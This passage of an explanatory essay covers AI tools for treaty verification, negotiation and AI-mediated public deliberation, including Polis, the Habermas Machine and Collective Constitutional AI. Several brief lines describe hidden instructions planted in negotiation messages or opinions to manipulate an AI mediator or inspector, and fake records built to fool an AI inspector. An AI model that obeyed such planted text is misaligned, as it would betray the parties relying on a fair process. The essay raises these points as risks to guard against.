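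There is little evidence about treaties themselves. *Large Language Models and International Law* lists drafting new legal instruments and negotiating positions among the possible uses of AI, but one of its case studies is about a different task, identifying customary international law. *TradeWar* (2026) tests AI agents in simulated trade negotiations and warns that its simplified setting is not meant for real policy recommendations. The 13 conflict-zone negotiators interviewed for *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) wanted help with analysing cases and generating ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias. Inject+Voss suggests that the worry about confidentiality is well founded.

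### AI inspectors

Suppose two governments agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training any one model. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal its training methods. *Structured transparency* means arrangements that reveal an agreed fact about sensitive information and nothing else. In Forethought's version for rivals, both sides hire an AI auditor, and one of them gives it access to its records.

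| | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the inspector examines | Records of computing use, training logs, and anything else it asks for because it seems to be missing |
| What it reveals | Whether any training run exceeded the limit, and how satisfied it is that it had full access and that nobody tried to mislead it |
| What stays secret | Everything else. The inspector's operators delete the data after the report |
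| What the inspected government must trust | That the inspector will not leak or keep its secrets |
| What the other government must trust | That the inspector is unbiased and saw the real records |

An AI inspector could read far more than a human one, and its operators could erase its memory. But both governments must trust whoever built it. An American government is unlikely to accept a Chinese model as its inspector, or vice versa. Forethought hopes that future hardware could prove to both sides which program it is running, and that the program can't retain data or secretly send it out. This would reduce the need to trust a third party, but the technology is not ready.

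The questions also need care, because each yes-or-no answer can rule out half the remaining possibilities. A government that could ask any 20 yes-or-no questions about its rival's computing capacity could narrow a million possible figures to one. The two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector answers them.

An inspector that misses many violations could still deter cheating. Suppose that complying is worth 6 points to a government, cheating undetected is worth 10, and being caught cheating is worth 2 because the other side retaliates. If the inspector catches a share *d* of violations, cheating is worth 10 − 8*d* on average, which is less than 6 when *d* exceeds one half. But this assumes that the other side can still retaliate in time. If a government could gain a decisive lead before anyone caught it, the prospect of being caught later would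 not deter it much.

False alarms are a harder problem. An AI inspector might check 1,000 training runs a year, of which one breaks the limit. If it catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs, it will raise about ten false alarms a year, and any one alarm will have only about a 9% chance of being real. To settle each case, human inspectors would need to see some of the secrets that the AI inspector was supposed to protect. If they don't look, the governments may accuse each other of cheating when neither has.

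An inspected government might also deceive the system. It could build fake records for the inspector to read. Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. The government could also hide instructions in its documents, as Inject+Voss did in its messages. Or it could keep an undeclared data centre, and even an inspector that reads records perfectly would find nothing wrong.

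Physical inspection could help with these problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for them. They conclude that strong verification is possible if governments have enough political will. However, governments that distrust each other enough to need verification may also be the least willing to allow visits. It would make sense for people to look for undeclared chips while AI systems read the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that researchers know little about how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses without creating new ones.

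Verification with AI may be easier to start within a country, where a public body often has the legal power to demand records. Forethought suggests that AI systems could compare an institution's public statements with its internal documents, inside a secure environment, and alert people to serious discrepancies. Its example is the British Post Office, where faults in an IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A regulator could check an AI company's claims about its safety tests in the same way. Developers could first try the method on documents that are now public from past cases, such as the emails of the failed energy company Enron. Continuous access to an institution's records would probably need new laws.

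### Deals against outsiders

The obstacles that prevent useful agreements also prevent harmful ones. Two companies that want to keep prices high have to agree on a price and check that neither is secretly undercutting the other. A confidential AI inspector would do that checking as well for companies as it does for governments. If each company gained 10 by fixing prices and their customers lost 30, a mediator that aims to satisfy both companies would still recommend the deal, because the customers aren't part of the negotiation.

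Forethought warns that AI tools for negotiating agreements could also help AI companies collude against the rest of society, or help small groups plot a coup. Plotters currently take a large risk whenever they approach a possible ally. A confidential matchmaking service could introduce them only to people who already want to join.

It isn't always clear which agreements count as collusion. If AI companies agree to slow down, they give up some competition that would have benefited their customers, but they may protect everyone else from a disaster. They may also use safety as an excuse to keep out smaller rivals. If an inspector reports only whether the companies kept the agreement, outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so someone who represents them needs to see the terms.

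### Binding threats and early commitments

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose two governments have 10 points of benefit to divide and would normally split them equally. A new tool lets either government bind itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 8. If only one does so, the other's best response is to accept the remaining 2. If both do so, no deal is possible and both get nothing.

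Each government must now decide without knowing what the other will do. If its rival commits with probability *p*, then

value of committing = 8 × (1 − *p*)

value of not committing = 2 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*)

These are equal when *p* = 0.6, so in the symmetric equilibrium each government commits 60% of the time. In 36% of cases, both commit and the talks collapse. Each government gets 3.2 points on average, instead of the 5 it would get without the tool, yet each has a reason to use the tool while the other might not. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a tool lets people bind themselves before they negotiate. A tool that binds people only to terms both have accepted is much safer, although people could still use it to build alliances that threaten a third party.

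Agreements can also bind people for too long. Forethought describes contracts that send disputes to AI arbitrators, which could release money held in escrow or impose penalties automatically. Cheap arbitration would allow many agreements that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. But an AI treaty based on this year's technology may soon be out of date. For example, a limit on computing power will achieve little once developers can get the same capabilities with a tenth as much. The European Union was able to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI because legislators could amend the law. If penalties had taken effect automatically, it would have had to pay them or override its own system.

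Expiry dates and rules for renegotiation help, but they also weaken the commitment, since a government that knows it can leave in two years may prepare to race once it leaves. I see no general solution, and the right length for an agreement depends on whether bad terms or a collapse would be worse. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", AI tools that check a set of rules for loopholes and likely failures before people adopt it. People could also use these tools to find weaknesses to exploit, so Forethought thinks the tools should be widely available.

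### Favouring defence

Forethought nevertheless thinks speeding up some coordination technology would do more good than harm. It argues that people may need such tools to get through the development of advanced AI safely, that somebody will build them anyway, and that careful developers can choose versions that are hard to misuse. It describes the question as open and asks for more analysis.

The argument that someone will build these AI tools anyway is strongest for commercial negotiation, because companies such as Walmart already use AI to negotiate with suppliers. It is weaker for confidential inspection, where Forethought expects high costs and benefits spread too widely for companies to profit from them. A careful developer who builds the first good AI inspector may therefore bring forward its misuse as well as its benefits.

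Whether a tool favours defence depends largely on which obstacle it removes. Small groups with a common interest can already talk easily, because five people have only 10 pairs who might need to compare views, while 1,000 people have 499,500. Tools that make open discussion easier should therefore help large groups most, including the outsiders whom a cartel would exploit. Conspirators usually lack a way to trust each other in secret, and confidential matchmaking and monitoring would give them one.

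This suggests keeping the information confidential but making the agreement public. Two governments could publish their treaty and the questions that the AI inspector will answer, while keeping their training methods secret. If the inspector only worked on public agreements, price-fixers and coup plotters could not use it without exposing themselves. This rule would protect people only as long as conspirators couldn't get a version without it, and someone with a copy of the software could probably remove it. The rule would be harder to get around if the inspector relied on special hardware or on a reputation that an anonymous copy would lack.

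Who adopts these tools first also matters. Forethought expects businesses to adopt them sooner than diplomats. Companies could then use AI to coordinate with one another before competition authorities have the tools to detect it, and well before any two governments trust an AI system to inspect a data centre. Richer parties may also have stronger agents that win them better deals.

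## How AI systems combine the views of many people

Suppose a town of 50,000 people is considering whether to close its high street to cars. Each government negotiating a treaty can refuse to sign, but the town can't give every resident a veto, so it needs another way to turn thousands of opinions into one decision. The council can consult residents in four ways.

| Method | What residents contribute | What the council gets |
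|---|---|---|
| Poll | Answers to fixed questions, from a sample of residents | The share of people who hold each view |
| Vote | A choice among fixed options, or a ranking of them | A winner |
| Deliberation | Reasons, and replies to other people's reasons | Recommendations from people who may have changed their minds |
| AI-mediated deliberation | Opinions and criticisms in their own words | Statements drafted by an AI system, with evidence of how much support they have |

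The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine equality, mass participation and careful thought. A vote can include everyone and count them equally, but nobody has to think about the question first. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative group meets to discuss an issue, gives people time to think but has room for only a few. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could ease this problem. AI might let many more people deliberate, because a model can read far more opinions than a human facilitator can.

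### One set of preferences, three winners

Any method that produces a single answer needs a rule for combining preferences, and the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose nine residents rank three statements: (A) close the street to cars, (B) leave it open, and (C) close it at weekends.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |
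| 2 | C | B | A |

If the council counts only first choices, A wins with four. If it compares the options head to head, C wins, because five residents prefer C to A and six prefer C to B. An instant run-off elects B. It eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and passes C's two votes to B, which then beats A by five to four.

C looks like the best compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The *Schulze method*, which some AI mediators use, would choose C because C beats each rival head to head, and the method always picks such an option if one exists. If none exists, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory.

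### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, the program that organisers used in Taiwan's consultation on Uber, doesn't ask people to rank anything. Residents write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It resembles a poll in which the respondents write most of the questions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who built it, describe the calculation:

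1. The program makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike appear close together.
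3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups and chooses the number that separates them most clearly.
4. It looks for statements that set one group apart and for statements that all groups tend to accept.

To find shared statements, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies the estimates together:

chance of agreement in a group = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

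Suppose one group has 80 residents and another has 20. All 80 in the large group agree that the street should close, and all 20 in the small group disagree. The statement scores 81/82 × 1/22 = 0.04, although 80% of residents agree with it. A second statement, that the street should close at weekends, has 60% support in each group and scores 49/82 × 13/22 = 0.35. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, for much the same reason that Community Notes scores notes higher when both sides support them.

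The groups Polis finds depend partly on the software, though officials and journalists often report them as a discovery about the public. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis looks for at least two groups, so even a town in near-complete agreement would normally appear divided. Each update also starts from the previous one, so the final groups can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He doesn't claim his numbers are more correct, but he advises organisers to do their own analysis afterwards.

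*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. Filling gaps with averages also makes people who vote rarely look more moderate than they are. Small and colleagues correct for this second problem by moving such people outwards on the map. Someone who has voted on 10 of 100 statements moves out by a factor of √(100/10), or about 3.2. They also reported a bug that weakened this correction in heavily moderated conversations. The map is a useful summary, but a council shouldn't attach much importance to whether the map shows two groups or three.

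### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has already written. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built, drafts new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give the numbers of drafts it uses. With five residents, it would work like this:

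1. Each resident spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph about the high street.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from the five paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on what that resident wrote.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine does all this four times, which leaves four statements.
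5. The residents rank the four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each resident privately criticises the winning statement. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the residents rank those.
7. The residents choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tests that removed parts of the system suggested that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

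### The 2024 experiments and their critics

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers put 439 of them into 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

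The researchers then tested whether the process left groups less divided. They measured "group agreement", the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. In three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

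Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. But opinions also seemed to converge when people preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI in particular.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts. Group agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population grew from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

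That assembly is a replication by the original team. Much of the work since then has been criticism and new designs, and an independent team's comparison of the machine with professional mediators would be more informative. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the 2024 result is "underdetermined". High ratings for the statement could mean that the participants reasoned their way to common ground or that the machine found wording nobody minded. Participants' opinions also converged, which is some evidence for the first explanation, but people might also move towards a statement because it seems to be what the group thinks.

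*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The participants didn't see any AI output, so they might become more willing after trying it. But if sceptics stay away, an otherwise fair process will leave out their views.

### Generative social choice

A town that disagrees deeply about the high street may not want a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that can produce a short list of statements representing the main views in proportion to how many people hold them. Social choice is the mathematical study of voting, and "generative" means that an AI model can write new options.

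Suppose 100 residents are to get a list of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. The method has three steps:

1. Find a statement and 20 people such that even the least satisfied of the 20 likes it as much as possible.
2. Put the statement on the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has five statements.

Fish and colleagues proved that this gives *balanced justified representation*. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher, at least one of them gets a statement from the list that they rate 5 or higher. The same is true for any other rating.

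To see why, suppose the method did fail such a group, and consider the first round in which it set aside any of the group's members. All the members were still available when that round began, so the method could have chosen 20 of them and the statement they all rate at 5 or more. It must therefore have chosen a statement that everyone it set aside in that round rates at 5 or more. At least one of those people belongs to the group, so the method did not fail the whole group.

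Making the groups equal in size also matters. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that under a weaker guarantee, two very popular opinions might satisfy the rule for a list of seven, leaving the other five places unconstrained. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) extends the method to statements that take up different amounts of space, and notes that a list can mislead by giving equal space to opposite opinions when one is more common than the other.

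The proof assumes the AI can always find the best statement for a group and predict exactly how much each person will like it. It also assumes the AI can consider everyone at once, which is impossible for a large enough population. Fish and colleagues show that consulting random samples is enough if people's preferences have some structure, for instance if they depend mainly on a few underlying values. Without such structure, no practical method that considers only a small part of the population at a time can give the guarantee.

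Real models only approximate these assumptions. In a pilot on abortion policy, the AI's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers drew up five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and asked another 100 to rate them. They then assigned 20 raters to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of these raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But 78 said the same of a list that GPT-4o wrote in response to a simple request, so most of the success came from having a capable model and five statements to choose from. The more elaborate method does have a guarantee, which should be more valuable when a simple summary goes wrong.

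### Agreement too vague to use

"The high street should work for everyone" would probably score well in Polis and might please the Habermas Machine's users, but it wouldn't help the council decide whether to install bollards. When choosing which statements to show, Polis also favours those that people have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, a statement with ten "agree" votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes. A bug removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026.

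*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) suggests giving more weight to approval on the issues that matter most to the discussion. Fish and colleagues ask people how well a statement captures their whole view, so bland statements should score poorly. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains that Polis also identifies statements that divide the groups.

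Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, argued in 2024 that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions and provide a shared basis for later proposals. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The designers' argument works if the statement is a starting point, but a council that needs a decision will still have to put definite options to its residents.

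### Minority views in summaries

A summary can also be specific but leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models by having them summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions. The researchers scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

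These gaps are numerically small, but the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models also differed by only 0.07. Another AI model gave the scores, and its judgements had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Letting people criticise the Habermas Machine's draft seems to increase the minority's influence. In the 2024 experiments by Tessler and colleagues, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Chooi and colleagues object that an average doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. The Schulze method can override a minority however strongly its members object. Suppose the machine drafts one statement that insults a minority and 99 neutral ones that everyone considers interchangeable.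 The insulting statement wins if a bare majority prefers it.

They propose letting groups block statements in proportion to their size. A group can block a statement if

share of people in the group + share of statements they all prefer to it > 100%

In the example with nine residents, the four who like A best (44% of residents) prefer two of the three statements (67%) to B. These percentages add up to 111%, so the four can block B. The five who rank A last can block A, and no group can block C. With the 99 neutral statements, any group of more than 1% of the people could block the insult. Chooi and colleagues tested this rule on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, so they have yet to show that real groups like the results.

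Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, accept in their 2026 paper that its voting rule could be changed, calling it a "transparent lever" that could give minorities more influence. Fish and colleagues' guarantee also protects minorities, but only large ones. On a list of five statements, a view shared by 15 of 100 people may not appear at all.

### Organised participants

Suppose a motoring club recruits 30 members to join the Polis conversation about the high street and vote against weekend closure. If Polis places them in one of the existing groups, they lower that group's level of agreement. If they form a third group, they nearly have a veto, because the score for weekend closure falls from 0.35 to 0.35 × 1/32 = 0.01. The multiplication protects minorities, but it also gives a near-veto to anyone who can organise a separate bloc.

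Small and colleagues say that Polis discourages trolling, and organisers can require participants to log in or remove abusive statements. These measures stop some abuse, but the club's members may be real residents who follow every rule. Organisers can also influence the result themselves, by choosing the opening statements or misusing moderation. Gelauff found that organisers prepared a median of 23 statements before the conversation opened, and that in about half of the conversations a moderator had to accept each new statement before anyone saw it.

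The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because they leave less room for exaggeration. Someone who hates a statement can put it last, but can't make the dislike count ten times as much. Tessler and colleagues also recommend choosing participants carefully so that they represent everyone affected. Random selection is probably the best protection against overrepresentation, because a club with 1% of a town's residents would get about two seats in an assembly of 200. But it also excludes nearly everyone, which prevents the mass participation these tools were meant to provide.

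A participant can attack the model itself by hiding instructions in an opinion, as one agent did in the negotiation experiments. Fish and colleagues say their system needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions.

### Bias in the drafts

Voting can't correct a bias that all the drafts share. If the model never drafts a statement about disabled drivers, nobody can vote for one. The designers tested for bias in the 2024 experiments by checking whether groups moved towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But their measure placed each statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", so it would have missed a bias in the machine's choice of reasons or alternatives to include.

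In the criticism round, residents can add what is missing if they notice it. Fish and colleagues propose a further check under the motto "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's list, and it would be adopted only if no participant's statement shows that the list has failed a large enough group. This would give residents the final say, but they would have more to read.

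### Simulated citizens

Reading and writing take time, and *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now what limits these systems. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A more modest use is to speak only for people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this in an assembly of 19 students discussing campus sustainability, using a tool that listened to the conversation and simulated comments from absent stakeholders. Participants said the tool raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but they found some comments too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views.

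Simulated people may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports this problem. If it also occurs with political questions, a simulated assembly would overstate how far residents agree, which is what the council most wants to know.

Even a fairly accurate simulation can get a close decision wrong. In the example, C beats A five to four. Suppose a model predicts each resident's choice between A and C correctly 87% of the time, which is about how often Fish and colleagues' system put two ratings in the right order. If its errors are independent, it will predict the group's choice correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

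The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both rely on such predictions, but only to find promising statements, which are then put to real people. This seems sensible, because a simulation can reject thousands of drafts before anyone has to read them. A wrong prediction at that stage may eliminate a good draft, but a bad draft would still need real people's approval. If the council let simulated residents make the final choice, the real residents would have no chance to correct the model's mistakes about them.

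## Using AI-mediated deliberation to decide how AI is governed

The companies that decide how chatbots behave don't answer to voters as elected governments do, although hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps more than a billion, use their products. Governments consult the public about AI laws, often by publishing a draft and waiting for written replies, but this is slow and favours organisations with policy staff. Since 2023, several AI companies and the government of Taiwan have tried online deliberation instead, often using AI to help run the discussions or analyse the results.

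### OpenAI's ten grants

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten winning teams, including the one behind generative social choice.

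OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarised what the teams learned, much of it about how hard it is to find out what the public thinks. Some teams found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, found that automatic transcription worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some of this may have been noise, since two random samples of 200 people can differ by nearly ten percentage points even when nobody has changed their mind.

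The Collective Dialogues team looked for guidelines that opposing groups could all accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But in each session, a few people felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

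The grants produced prototypes and published code, and OpenAI left the changes to its rules for later. It said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

### From public statements to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI, went further and trained a model on what people asked for. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI system compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes the model more likely to respond that way. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, described how they got from public opinion to a model:

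1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. The participants used a modified version of Polis, in which they had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
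3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
4. Polis sorted the participants into two groups and, as usual, scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was a score of 0.723.
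5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

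| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Similarity to the opinions of American political groups | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

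The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models were equally harmless, but they also report a barely statistically significant difference in Anthropic's favour. The difference was small, since a 22-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. Their table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but their text treats a higher score as better. The gap may partly reflect how often each constitution repeated the idea, because Anthropic's uses the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers removed repetition from the public's.

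The participants had asked for impartiality, and the model trained on their principles more often declined to give political opinions. This may explain why it resembled the public less than the other model did. It was more willing to answer factual questions. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

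Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that public input can move a model in roughly the intended direction, but it doesn't show that the model does what the public asked.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, though the scoring required more than a simple majority of each group. With a cut-off of 0.723, at least 72% of each group had to agree with a statement, and if only 80% of one group agreed, about 90% of the other had to. But this protects only the two groups that Polis found. If a tenth of each group objected to every principle, every principle could still pass.

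### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums give participants more time to learn and talk. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, which Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human. They read arguments for and against each proposal, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Stanford's software moderated the video discussions, managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk. A control group of another 1,108 people only answered the surveys.

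Chang and colleagues are optimistic in saying that the results apply to the general population of each country, because only 9.4% of the people interviewed for the first survey went on to take part. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from the rest of the population in other ways.

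Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought its effect was positive rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. This result suits the interests of a company that sells AI. But participants also became more aware of at least one fault, since agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by over 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. That makes it less likely that the briefing simply advertised the product.

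Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) says the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. The effect on Meta itself is harder to trace. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the commitment was "very real" but that the company was still working out how best to use such input. In March 2026, Meta's overview of the forums gave one example of a product change, an automatic speech detection tool for virtual worlds, which came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. A further forum on AI in October 2024 involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

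### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

Taiwan may have turned public advice into law. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs began working with CIP in May 2023 and held workshops on AI in Taipei and Tainan that summer, according to the ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*. On 23 March 2024 it held a larger assembly on how online platforms should use AI against false information. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose software the assembly used, counted 447 participants.

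The ministry recruited most of the participants by text message, as it explained in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. It sent 200,000 messages at random and received 1,760 valid responses. It then chose people from this group to match the population by gender, age and region. The assembly was much less representative in education, since about 88% of the participants had a college or graduate degree.

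The organisers asked whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. Participants wanted both. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. People became more cautious on some questions. For example, support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83.1% to 55.6%.

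Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the cabinet approved its anti-fraud package on 9 May, about seven weeks after the assembly. The legislature passed the main law on 12 July, according to Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. This was fast for legislation, but slower than Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has since described. Tang said that participants' ideas for regulating advertisements became law only two months after the assembly, and cited official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%. In another account, however, Tang also dates the law to July.

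It's less clear how much of the law came from the assembly. The ministry wrote only that the results would "correspond to" a draft the cabinet had recently proposed. About 90% of participants supported heavy fines for platforms before the discussion and 85.5% afterwards, so an ordinary poll would have given legislators much the same result. The assembly could add some evidence that people still support the fines after hearing the other side. If scams really fell by 94%, that is evidence for the law rather than for the assembly, and the law also imposed duties on financial and telecommunications companies.

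The assembly also gave Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs a reason to talk to the companies. On 17 April the ministry met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reports in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI* that Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to let its evaluation centre test their language models.

### Regular global surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asks people around the world about AI every other month through its Global Dialogues, using an AI system that collects their reasons as well as their answers. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries, while its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues with over 10,000 people. The two may use different definitions, but an organisation that wants governments to rely on its data should explain the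 difference.

The index also reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives. If both figures come from the same question, the wording matters a lot, because someone may trust a chatbot to be honest without wanting it to govern. On another question in the review, only 28% thought an AI system should overrule existing rules or officials when it calculates that doing so would bring better results. The index found that 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

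CIP turns some public views into tests for AI models through a system called Weval. For one test, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. The process produced 107 criteria and, according to CIP, over 70% consensus across the political groups. CIP says Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from the dialogues, and that its evaluations influenced how developers tuned and released models. However, it does not name a model or rule that changed as a result.

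### OpenAI's Model Spec

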